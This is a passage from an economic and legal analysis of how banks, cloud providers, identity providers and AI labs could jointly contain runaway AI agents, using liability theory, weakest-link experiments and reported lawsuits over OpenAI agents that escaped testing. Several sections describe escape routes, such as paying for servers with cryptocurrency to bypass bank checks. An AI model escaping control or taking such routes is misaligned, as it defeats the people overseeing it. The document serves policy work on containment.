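Moore and Clayton estimate that an extra $326 million a year is at risk for the two firms alone. They call the underlying model "rough and ready", and the estimate is less reliable than the measured delays. Even the delays may partly reflect which sites the firms missed, since sites that are hard to find may also be hard to remove.

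The two researchers proposed that the firms exchange their raw lists, as antivirus companies had exchanged malware samples since the early 1990s. An executive at Cyveillance, one of the takedown firms, replied that the best firms had spent heavily on detection and would leave the business if they had to give the results to weaker competitors. This objection is serious because, under the best-shot rule, everyone depends on the firm that detects most, but it applies only to sharing without payment. The banks benefited most and already paid the takedown firms, so they could have required sharing in their contracts and compensated the firms that contributed most.

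A bank that recognises a runaway agent has as little reason to warn its competitors as the takedown firms had to share their lists.

### Making banks pay for cash-machine fraud

Changing who pays for fraud tests whether companies respond to the harm they bear. An old comparison is between how American and British banks treated customers who denied making a cash machine withdrawal. American banks generally had to refund the customer or prove the claim false, while British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying.

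Anderson and Moore, in their article on the economics of information security, report that British banks spent more on security than American banks but suffered more fraud. They argue that British bank staff became careless because they could dismiss customers' complaints. American banks had to pay for their mistakes, which gave them a reason to find out which precautions worked. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the law. It does suggest that liability can lead a company to spend its security budget more effectively, as well as affect how much it spends.

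### The American chip-card shift

Card networks in the United States moved liability again in October 2015. Until then, the bank that issued a card usually paid when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. Under the new rule, the shop or its bank paid if the card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it. This put the cost on whoever hadn't adopted the safer technology, which is a direct way to strengthen the weakest link.

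The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud therefore rose by about $0.4 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so criminals switching methods can't account for all of the rise in remote fraud. But chips don't protect a purchase in which the buyer only types in a card number, and British card fraud had moved online after a similar change.

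An AI agent would also pay online. The American experience suggests that containment rules should not make companies liable for one route while leaving another open.

### The British rule on scams

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim makes the transfer, perhaps to a fake seller or to somebody posing as the police. The receiving bank opened the account that the scammer uses, but in the United Kingdom it often bore little of the cost. Since October 2024, the sending and receiving firms there have had to split the refund equally, up to a limit of £85,000 (Payment Expert, 2026).

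Receiving firms needed the incentive most. According to Plenitude Consulting's summary of the regulator's data from before the rule, smaller receiving firms had a fraud rate by value 41 times that of the 14 largest banking groups. Scammers could evidently find firms much easier to use than the big banks.

The regulator commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Frontier Economics, whose *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that scam losses fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, on Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) reports that the number of scams fell by about 35,000 and that the firms with the worst records improved most. The improvement at the worst firms is especially relevant to a weakest-link problem.

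The refund requirement probably caused only part of the fall in scam losses. Losses in the first half of 2024 were already 18 per cent lower than a year before. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) finds that firms had been strengthening their controls since 2023, and that the requirement was a significant reason but not the only one. Some of the early decline may therefore have come from firms preparing for the requirement, and some of the later decline may have had other causes.

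More recent data raise doubt about whether the improvement has lasted. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) notes that firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far. Over the rule's first 18 months, they refunded 88 per cent of the money lost in the scams it covers. If that share also held in the latest quarter, losses were running at about £330 million a year, close to the £350 million or so that Frontier's figures imply for the period before the rule. The comparison is rough because the Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, counts claims by the date a firm closes them, while Frontier counts scams by the date of payment. The two also cover somewhat different payments.

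Critics call the rule an "expensive refund mechanism" that doesn't stop scams at their source. Banks also feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless or invite false claims. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) has seen no sign that people have become significantly less cautious, and the evaluation found no significant problem of this kind either.

It is harder to tell where the scammers went. The rule doesn't cover international payments, so a fall in losses on Faster Payments doesn't rule out that scammers switched to persuading victims to send money abroad. The social networks and phone companies through which scammers reach their victims don't have to contribute to refunds.

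Splitting losses equally between the sending and receiving banks can also leave each with too little reason to prevent them. Suppose a receiving bank could prevent £100,000 of losses by spending £60,000 on better checks. It would save only its £50,000 share, so it wouldn't pay for the checks. Whether a different split would work better is a question for liability theory.

### Adding phone companies and platforms

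Singapore and Australia have extended responsibility for scams beyond banks. Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, a bank bears a phishing victim's loss if it failed to carry out a listed duty, such as sending alerts in real time. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block fraudulent text messages as required, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

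This gives a phone company a reason to care about money it never handles. But the framework covers only phishing in which the thief makes the payment, and most scam victims in Singapore transfer the money themselves. Losses from all scams recorded by Singapore's police fell about 13 per cent from a year earlier, to S$456 million, in the first half of 2025. Most of those losses fall outside the framework, so the decline is weak evidence of the framework's effect or of where phishers went.

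Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, provides for duties on banks, phone companies and some digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with large fines for failures. Reported scam losses had already fallen by about a quarter in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, so the law could easily get credit for a decline that began before it. The earlier fall also suggests that voluntary cooperation and public warnings may reduce losses without liability.

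Neither scheme has yet produced evidence as good as Britain's, but their design is closer to what containment needs. A runaway agent would also pass through several kinds of company, and the company best placed to stop it might not be the one that loses money.

### How an agent differs from a scammer

The spam sellers were easy to find because they had to take payments from strangers, so anybody could place an order and trace the bank. A runaway agent that rents a server is making payments rather than taking them, and its payments may look like those of any small business. If the agent sold work online, clients could trace its account as the researchers traced the spam sellers', but they would have no reason to try unless they suspected something.

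Fraud controls also depend on victims reporting losses. When a cardholder disputes a payment or a scam victim asks for a refund, the bank looks at the account that received the money. An agent that steals would also leave victims, but one that spends its operator's funds or its own earnings might not, at least until it used what it bought to harm somebody. Liability for scams gives banks no direct reason to look for the second kind of agent, although better checks on new accounts would help against both.

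Speed also matters more against agents. A complaint that closes an account within 30 days is useful against a seller who hopes to trade for years, but OpenAI's agents moved from Modal to Hugging Face within days. To stop agents that move this fast, banks would have to hold suspicious payments before investigating them, which would delay some honest customers' payments.

Agents may also find it easier to replace a bank. Human sellers spent weeks arranging new accounts, while an agent could apply to many banks at once. Agents would lose this advantage if every bank required something they can't easily supply, such as an in-person visit, but many real customers would object to that.

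### What cryptocurrency does to the choke point

When the spam sellers lost their card accounts, some tried to take PayPal or Bitcoin instead. McCoy and colleagues report that by all accounts this failed. They suggest that how well such alternatives work depends partly on whether buyers are familiar with them and on how easily buyers can find another shop that takes cards.

A runaway agent wouldn't have this problem, because it would be the buyer. It would need only one seller of computing that accepts cryptocurrency, rather than thousands of shoppers willing to learn how to use it. Bitcoin's failure in 2012 is therefore poor evidence that banks would be a choke point for agents.

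In the earlier layer example, ten strict banks let an agent through the payments layer 9.6 per cent of the time and held its overall chance of success to 4.1 per cent. Suppose the agent also has a separate 50 per cent chance of getting cryptocurrency and finding a seller that will take it. Its chance of being able to pay rises to 55 per cent, and its overall chance of success to 23 per cent. Even perfect checks at all ten banks would lower the overall chance only to 21 per cent.

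Cryptocurrency also has choke points. Exchanges that convert it into ordinary money can check their customers. The companies that issue the main stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar) can freeze tokens in a particular account. Most transactions are also public, so investigators can follow the money once they know which account belongs to the agent. But an agent that earns Bitcoin and spends it directly on servers needs neither an exchange nor a stablecoin, so only the company renting out the servers is in a position to question the payment.

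## Liability rules that make each company take enough care

A British receiving bank that had to refund scam losses in full, instead of paying half, would have enough reason to buy any checks that cost less than the losses they prevent. With a runaway agent, more than two companies can affect the outcome, so it is harder to say who should pay. Varian works out who should pay first when the companies' efforts add up, and then when the outcome depends on the weakest link.

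### When efforts add up, one company should pay for everyone's losses

Suppose two parties' efforts add up and party 1 can supply effort more cheaply. If the system fails, party 1 must pay a charge equal to party 2's loss, v₂. On average, it now gains

v₁ · P(x₁ + x₂) − v₂ · [1 − P(x₁ + x₂)] − c₁ · x₁

More effort brings party 1 its own benefit and also makes the charge less likely, so it stops when

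(v₁ + v₂) · P′(x₁ + x₂) = c₁

P′ is the extra chance of success from a little more effort. The left side of the condition includes the benefit to both parties, so party 1 chooses the social optimum. Varian's paper prints the charge with a plus sign, both here and in the weakest-link case. This must be a misprint, because a plus sign would reward party 1 for failure and put v₁ − v₂ on the left side.

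In the four-firm example, charging the lab for the other firms' $16 million of losses would raise its effort from 3.00 to the optimal 3.58. The group would gain only about $0.2 million, because the lab was already doing nearly enough. The charge matters more when another company could do the work at lower cost. If the cloud provider could supply effort at half the lab's cost, it would still leave the work to the lab without such a charge. Charging it for the other firms' $28 million of losses would lead it to supply ln 72 = 4.28 units for $2.1 million and contain the agent 98.6 per cent of the time. If the lab were charged instead, it would spend $3.6 million and contain the agent 97.2 per cent of the time.

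Lawyers call the company that can prevent harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider. Varian cites a warning by the legal economist Steven Shavell that this company should bear all the liability only in special circumstances, such as when safety depends on the sum of the companies' efforts.

In this model, the charge can go to the victims or to the state. A fully compensated victim has no reason to make an effort, but when efforts are summed, the other firms make none at the optimum anyway. Varian calls this result delicate. If compensation exceeds the loss, a compensated company may gain from a failure, and he expects each failure to attract many plaintiffs seeking as much as they can get.

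### Why full compensation fails at the weakest link

Under strict liability, a party pays for harm it caused however careful it was. Suppose the weakest-link rule applies and the lab must compensate the other three firms in full whenever an agent escapes. The bank then has its $4 million whether or not the agent stays contained, so it spends nothing on precautions. The minimum effort falls to zero whatever the lab does, and the agent always escapes, although the firms could have contained it 75 per cent of the time without liability.

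Fining every firm and compensating nobody would avoid this problem but could make the firms spend too much. If each firm's fine equals the other firms' losses, each acts as though it had the whole $36 million at stake and matches the others' efforts up to 3.58 units. At that level, they would contain the agent 97 per cent of the time but spend $14.3 million between them. Their net benefit would be $20.7 million, less than the $21.5 million in the best equilibrium without fines.

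Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a party pays for harm only if it took less than due care, the level of precaution that a court or regulator requires. The court sets due care at the social optimum x*, where

(v₁ + v₂) · P′(x*) = c₁ + c₂

Suppose party 2 takes due care. Party 1 gains nothing by doing more, because the minimum would stay at x*. If it does less, it has to pay for party 2's losses as well as bear its own, so a little more effort is worth

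(v₁ + v₂) · P′(x₁) − c₁

Each unit of effort adds less than the one before, so P′ is larger below x* than at x*. The expression is therefore greater than c₂, which is positive, and party 1 gains by raising its effort all the way to x*. Careful companies owe one another nothing, so each still bears its own losses and has a reason to prevent them.

Varian adds that a negligence rule also works when efforts combine in other ways, but the court may then have to require different levels of care from different companies. Under the best-shot rule, for example, one company should supply 3.58 units and the others none. Requiring 3.58 units from all four would waste $10.75 million.

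### How much the bank must expect to pay

In the four-firm example, due care requires ln 9 = 2.20 units of effort from each firm, but the bank would choose only 1.39. If all four take due care, the agent stays contained eight times out of nine, and the bank gains 4 × 8/9 − 2.20 = $1.36 million.

Suppose instead that the bank takes less than due care and expects to pay an average of D million in damages per failure, allowing for the cases in which nobody can prove its carelessness. For D up to 5, its best effort short of due care is ln(4 + D), and it gains

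3 − ln(4 + D)

With no liability, this is $1.61 million, so the bank is better off by about $0.26 million if it falls short of due care. Once D reaches $1.16 million, the bank does better by complying. A failure costs the other three firms $32 million, so the bank will take due care if it expects to pay 3.6 per cent of the harm to others. The rule fails if victims can make the bank pay in full less than 3.6 per cent of the time.

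The threshold is low because meeting the standard frees the bank from all liability. Just below the standard, the bank is liable for every failure, including the one in nine that would have happened even if it had been careful. At D = 1.16, falling short saves the bank $0.56 million in effort but costs it $0.33 million in lost protection and $0.23 million in damages.

Courts usually require proof that carelessness caused the harm, which removes much of this advantage. If the bank pays only for failures that due care would have prevented, it raises its effort gradually as D rises. It reaches due care only when D is 5, or 15.6 per cent of the harm to others.

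| Firm | Effort without liability, if the others take due care | Damages needed if liable for every failure | Damages needed if liable only for failures it caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 2.20 | None | None |
| Cloud provider | 2.08 | $0.05 million (0.2% of harm to others) | $1 million (3.6%) |
| Identity provider or bank | 1.39 | $1.16 million (3.6%) | $5 million (15.6%) |

The last column better reflects how real courts work. It also suggests that liability is most needed where a company has little of its own at stake.

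### What courts would need to get right

To set due care correctly, a court would have to know how much containment is worth to everyone and how quickly more effort reduces the risk. Nobody has measured either for AI agents. A court that estimated the total value at half the true figure would set due care at 1.50 units, and a court that estimated it at double would set due care at 2.89. The first mistake would cost the group $1.2 million and the second $0.8 million. Either loss is a large part of the $1.8 million that a perfect standard would add to the best equilibrium without liability.

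A standard can also be so high that it does more harm than good. If due care were 4.00 units and victims could always collect, all four firms would comply to avoid paying damages. Their net benefit would be $19.3 million, lower than in the best equilibrium without liability.

But the firms may not be in their best equilibrium. If they had settled at 0.5 units each, for a net benefit of $12.2 million, even the standard of 1.50 would add nearly $10 million. Varian points out that due care gives the parties a focal point, a level of effort that each can expect the others to choose. A rough standard that every company knows may therefore be worth more than an exact one that emerges from years of court cases.

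Liability also depends on tracing the harm. In July, Hugging Face found the agents on its own servers but could not tell whose they were. A victim seeking damages from a bank would have to show which bank opened the agent's account, that its checks fell short, and that better checks would have stopped the agent. If each step succeeds half the time, independently of the others, victims collect in one case out of eight, which is too few to make the bank in the example take due care. A court could compensate by awarding successful victims damages a quarter larger than the harm.

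The company responsible for a harm often controls the evidence, and victims who never learn whose agent harmed them will not bring a claim against it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations, and many of the incidents may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

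The thresholds in the table also assume that the other firms take due care. If they stop at 0.5 units, the bank's extra effort protects nobody, and the bank gains only by avoiding liability. Even if it were liable for every failure, it would have to expect damages of $2.8 million per failure before it complied. If companies were liable only for failures they caused, each of the four could argue that the agent would have got past the others anyway. Courts can reject this argument by treating each company as a cause if its carelessness alone would have been enough to cause the failure, but the victim still has to prove that each one was careless.

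### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't pay more than it has. If an identity provider in the example has only $3 million and pays only for failures it caused, it will stop at 1.95 units of effort even if victims always win. A very large loss could exceed a lab's assets too. DigiNotar's bankruptcy shows that an identity provider that fails can harm far more people than it could compensate.

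Joint liability lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of several careless companies. That company can then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose a lab and an identity provider are equally to blame for a $30 million loss, but the provider has only $1 million. If each owes only its own share, the victims receive $16 million. Under joint liability, the lab pays $29 million and the victims recover everything.

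The provider pays $1 million either way, so joint liability gives it no direct reason to be more careful. But joint liability does give the lab a reason to check the provider before relying on it, and perhaps to insist on an audit. Such checks work only between companies that deal with each other, and a lab has no control over the bank where its runaway agent opens an account.

Mandatory insurance could give that bank, or a small identity provider, a reason to take care. A company that could never pay $30 million in damages may be able to afford an annual premium, and an insurer can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. But if the insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones, it will charge both the same. Any company that could have paid the damages itself then has less reason to take care, because the insurer would pay them instead.

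Some insurers are trying to avoid these risks, and with good reason, because a flaw in one popular model could lead thousands of customers to claim at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under an exclusion, a company must pay for its own failures, which gives a rich company a strong reason to be careful but leaves a poor company's victims with nothing.

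The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor operators to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all operators contribute to a common fund, no matter whose reactor failed. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety. A similar fund would suit AI labs, which face a weakest-link problem. But the Act also caps the industry's liability, and with a similar cap, others would still bear part of the cost of a catastrophe.

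Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI is making work much cheaper to do but not much cheaper to check, because checking depends on scarce human time. Companies therefore profit from using agents they haven't checked, while others bear part of the risk. They want liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare disasters, and they expect insuring the results of AI work to become a valuable business. Their argument also implies that this insurance will be hard to price, since an insurer has to check the agents too. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both may miss the same errors.

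Their argument also shows a weakness in negligence rules. If checking an agent's work costs more than the harm it prevents, due care doesn't require the check, and a company can deploy as many unchecked agents as it likes without being negligent. Suppose a task earns a company $2 but causes others $3 of harm on average, even when the company takes due care. The company would do the task under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. This matters if Choi is right that companies' main mistake is deploying too much AI for the protection they buy.

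### The law in December 2026

No court appears to have decided who must pay for damage caused by a runaway agent. Nguyen and colleagues list two federal inquiries into the July intrusion, one by a Senate subcommittee and one by the Federal Trade Commission. The attorneys general of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana are each looking into it too, and a group of states is doing so jointly.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first lawsuit over the intrusion on September 29. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). It seeks a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, but not damages. OpenAI says the case is without merit.

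California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares). The state says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs have had incidents, but that doesn't show OpenAI was careful, because a whole industry can be careless.

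California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, far too little to change how OpenAI runs its tests. But the court might count many more violations. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits, return money and change its practices, which could cost much more than the penalties.

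Hugging Face is not a party to the LASST suit, and no claim between the companies involved in the intrusion appears to be public.

If Hugging Face sued, California law would give it a plausible negligence claim. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except where the victims' own carelessness contributed. Since January 1, 2026, AB 316 has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence of other parties' fault, according to Public.Law's text of *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

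AB 316 therefore removes one defense but does not make labs strictly liable. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face should have found the credentials exposed in its public datasets, and that Modal's customer should have required a login. Hugging Face might also have trouble recovering some of its costs, because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases.

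OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that foreseeability requires only that a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. On this view, the published incidents put every lab on notice that agents may exceed their instructions. Blycha and colleagues also cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

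Product liability can make a manufacturer strictly liable for harm from a defective product, but American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes strict liability, negligence and public nuisance claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Because that case is about ChatGPT's effects on the public, a decision for Florida may not apply to a research model that a lab never released.

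In October, eight more states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) finds that many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against Meta, so these suits may do little to clarify who is liable for escaped agents.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Blycha and colleagues note that courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These powers could make it much easier to trace harm.

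However, the directive would do little for most victims of a runaway agent. Only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury or damage to their own property or data, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't claim. It probably doesn't cover a model that a lab uses only in its own research. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

### Should the lab alone be responsible?

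Making the lab solely responsible would be simple. The lab decides when to run the agent, what the agent can reach and how closely to monitor it. A victim would need to identify only one company, which would usually be richer than an identity provider. Courts would not have to set standards for thousands of banks and cloud providers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies exaggerate the difficulty of deciding who is liable.

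Which company the law holds liable may matter less when the companies do business with one another, because they can share the cost through their prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates its fees. Each firm can add its own safety training before competing for customers.

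In Tsoy's main model, only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge higher fees for a safer AI model, but it may invest too little because the firms keep some of the benefit. Making the provider liable for accidents gives similar results. Minimum safety standards increase investment, although strict ones reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

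Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers harms such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The agency can demand a lower fee if the model is unreliable. A stranger attacked by a runaway agent has no such deal with the lab, so it does matter whether the law makes the lab pay.

The case for spreading responsibility is that containment depends on the least careful company. If the lab compensates everyone in full, a bank has little reason to improve its checks, and one lax bank is enough for the agent to get through. The lab also may not be the company that runs the agent. AB 316 reflects this by covering those who modify or use AI as well as those who develop it.

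Combining the two approaches would avoid the compensation problem. Suppose the lab in the four-firm example is strictly liable but owes nothing to a firm that took less than due care. If the bank takes due care, it spends $2.20 million and is sure of its $4 million, so it gains $1.80 million. If it takes less, it gains at most $1.61 million. The bank therefore takes due care, as do the cloud provider and the identity provider. The lab, now with $36 million at stake, matches their 2.20 units of care, and the group reaches the optimum.

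This rule is easier to apply than ordinary negligence because nobody has to trace the failure to the bank. When the bank claims compensation, it only has to prove that it took its own precautions. It will comply as long as it expects the lab to compensate it after at least 57 per cent of failures.

The combined rule would not make a company take care if the agent never harms it. A cloud provider that earns money from renting servers to a runaway agent, for example, has no compensation to lose. Such companies would still need to be liable to others when they fail to make reasonable checks. It would therefore work better to combine strict liability for whoever runs the agent, reduced compensation for careless victims, and negligence liability for cloud providers, identity providers and banks than to use any one of these rules alone.

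This combination would work least well for agents built on open-weight models. The developer can't monitor every copy, and the person running one may be impossible to find or unable to pay. For those agents, a cloud provider or bank may be the only company that could have stopped the harm and can pay for it.

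## Getting every company up to a common standard

A weakest-link group can fall short because its members expect too little of one another, or because some of them have too little at stake. Laboratory experiments mostly concern the first problem. The players usually have identical payoffs, so they all want the same high level of effort and fail to reach it only if they doubt one another.

### What people do in weakest-link games

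Early results were encouraging. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested all three rules. When players moved in turn, they behaved much as theory predicts and free rode least under the weakest-link rule. They made only partial progress towards the best outcome when they chose simultaneously.

A year later, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, found something much worse. They had groups of 14 to 16 people choose effort levels from 1 to 7 over several rounds. A player who chose k in a group whose lowest choice was m earned, in dollars,

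0.60 + 0.20m − 0.10k

Each player earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. In all seven sessions, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third.

The number of players explains much of the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer's good result came from two-player games, as Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) note in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several experiments with seven effort levels. The table shows how often the lowest choice in the fifth round was the best or worst possible.

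| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

In van Huyck and colleagues' game, choosing a number one higher costs a player 10 cents. It earns an extra 20 cents only if everyone else chooses at least as high, so it raises the player's expected earnings only if the chance of that is above one half. Suppose each of the others is 90 per cent likely to do so, independently. The chance that they all do is 90 per cent with one other player, 53 per cent with six and 21 per cent with fifteen. A player in a large group can therefore consider each of the others reliable and still choose a low number.

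Familiarity matters too. Pairs did well when the same two people stayed together, but not when players met a randomly chosen partner each round.

Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, surveyed the experiments that followed and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They point out that the early experiments left out things real groups have, such as conversation and long acquaintance, and that adding them usually helps. This is a fair reason not to use van Huyck and colleagues' result as a forecast. Their conclusion is more reassuring about a handful of leading AI labs than about thousands of banks, because most of the successes came from small groups.

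### Letting one company go first

In Varian's theory, a weakest-link group reaches its best equilibrium if its members commit one at a time and can see earlier commitments. Cartwright and colleagues tested a simpler version with groups of four, using the same payoff formula. One player chose first, and the other three saw that choice before making their own.

Without a leader, players earned an average of 0.69 a round, slightly less than the 0.70 they would have earned if everyone had always chosen 1. With a leader, they earned 0.74 when the experimenters picked the leader at random and 0.80 when somebody volunteered, though that difference was not statistically significant. By the tenth round, the groups with leaders were earning about 0.85, an improvement but still far below the 1.30 they could have earned.

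Cartwright and colleagues blame the leaders more than the followers. After a leader chose 7, followers chose 5.5 on average. But leaders chose 7 in only 162 of 480 rounds, and chose 1 in 116. Going first is riskier because the leader has to rely on three other people, while each follower has already seen the leader's choice and has to rely on only two.

An AI lab is a natural leader because it usually has the most to lose from an escape. It could strengthen its own containment and publish the results of an outside test before asking cloud providers and banks to do more. Its example would have little effect if the other companies couldn't see what it had done, or if it had taken only a modest precaution.

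### Talking and paying to take part

Communication helps when everybody takes part and says something definite. In one experiment that Devetag and Ortmann describe, players could send a message stating the number they intended to choose, and groups quickly settled on the best outcome. In a two-player game with a similar problem, messages eliminated coordination failure when both players could send them, but a good deal of it remained when only one could.

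A speech by one person does less to help a group coordinate. After two rounds of play, Weber and three colleagues had one player read the group a statement encouraging them to coordinate. Cartwright and colleagues report that this worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten.

Players can also show their intentions by paying to take part. Two experiments sold places in the game, one by auction and the other for a fixed price, and Devetag and Ortmann report that this overcame coordination failure completely. With van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs, anyone who paid 80 cents to enter would be certain to lose money by choosing 1. The other players can work this out, so they have good reason to expect that person to choose a higher number.

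A large joining fee might do the same for a group of companies that agreed on a containment standard. The comparison is imperfect because the players could recover their fee only by cooperating, while a bank might pay for the publicity and keep opening accounts carelessly.

### Growing a careful group slowly

Since pairs coordinate easily, Weber tried building large groups by starting with two players and adding others, almost always one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine sessions, newcomers saw the lowest choice from every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had seen it. In three others, newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier rounds. Five comparison groups started with all twelve players.

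The lowest choice fell to 1 in all five comparison groups. Of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the group's history, three kept a lowest choice of 7 up to twelve members, which no group of that size had achieved before. Two more stayed at 3 or above for at least two rounds at full size, and the other four ended at 1. When newcomers knew nothing of the group's history, the lowest choice had fallen to 1 in all three groups by the time they had eight members.

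Patience also mattered. In a further experiment, Weber had one participant in each group act as manager and decide how fast to add people. All four managers expanded too quickly at first, and the lowest choice fell. Two started again, went more slowly and reached twelve members with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

These results favour starting a containment standard with a few careful companies and publishing their inspection results, so that each new member knows what the others do. But people waiting to join Weber's groups could not harm them, whereas a runaway agent can open an account at a bank that hasn't joined yet. A small group of careful banks therefore protects the public very little until it grows. Weber also notes that the experiment doesn't show what a group that is already large and careless should do, and banking may well be such a group.

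### Raising the reward

Players are more willing to trust one another when success pays more. Suppose again that each other player is 90 per cent likely to choose at least as high. For a step that costs 10 cents to be worthwhile, success has to pay about 14 cents with three other players and almost 49 cents with fifteen.

Jordi Brandts and David Cooper tested this in a game with five effort levels. According to Devetag and Ortmann, Brandts and Cooper kept the payoff from the worst outcome fixed, and groups succeeded more often as the payoff from the best outcome rose. Cartwright and colleagues add that even a temporary increase in that payoff reduces coordination failure afterwards. A government might therefore be able to subsidise better account checks for a few years, then stop once every bank expected the others to have them.

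Van Huyck and colleagues' results suggest caution about the last step. Midway through their sessions, they removed the penalty for choosing a higher number than the rest, and choices soon rose to the best level. When they restored the penalty, the groups fell back to the lowest level, including those that had just succeeded. Those groups had 14 to 16 members, whereas the experiments with higher rewards used groups of four, according to Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*. A temporary subsidy is therefore more likely to work for a few labs than for a whole banking system.

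### Refusing to deal with careless companies

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel found the most effective remedy. They ran the usual game for 30 rounds with groups of 8 and 24, then with other groups whose members could choose their partners. Two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's earnings depended on the lowest choice among their partners and were multiplied by the share of the group they interacted with.

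When players could choose their partners, those who picked high numbers in the early rounds excluded those who picked low ones, who then raised their numbers and were let back in. Soon everyone in groups of both sizes was picking 7 and interacting with everyone else in their group. Total earnings were 40 to 60 per cent higher than in groups without this choice of partners, which drifted to low effort, as in earlier experiments.

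Excluding a careless player leaves the careful ones almost as well off as if everyone had been careful. If 23 players choose 7 and one chooses 1, each careful player earns 10 points by interacting with everybody and 124 by excluding the careless player, compared with 130 if all 24 had chosen 7. The careless player earns nothing when everyone else excludes them.

Excluding a lax company would not stop agents from using it if only companies of the same kind took part. If nine strict banks refused to deal with a lax tenth, an agent could still open an account there. Companies in other layers must refuse, because the account is useless to the agent if no cloud provider will accept payment from that account.

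In the earlier example with ten companies in each of three layers, one bank with a 50 per cent chance of letting the agent in raised the agent's overall chance of success to 23 per cent. If all ten cloud providers refused that bank's payments, the agent's chance would fall to 3.7 per cent. If only five refused, the agent could rent from one of the other five, and its chance would be 16 per cent. Excluding a careless company is therefore a weakest-link problem too, and it works best where a few companies control access, as when browser makers stopped accepting certificates from careless issuers.

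Governments use the same method against countries with weak controls on money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, inspects countries' controls and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses and a "black list" of the worst. It cannot fine anyone, but banks elsewhere check customers from listed countries more closely or drop them, which gives businesses in those countries a reason to demand better controls.

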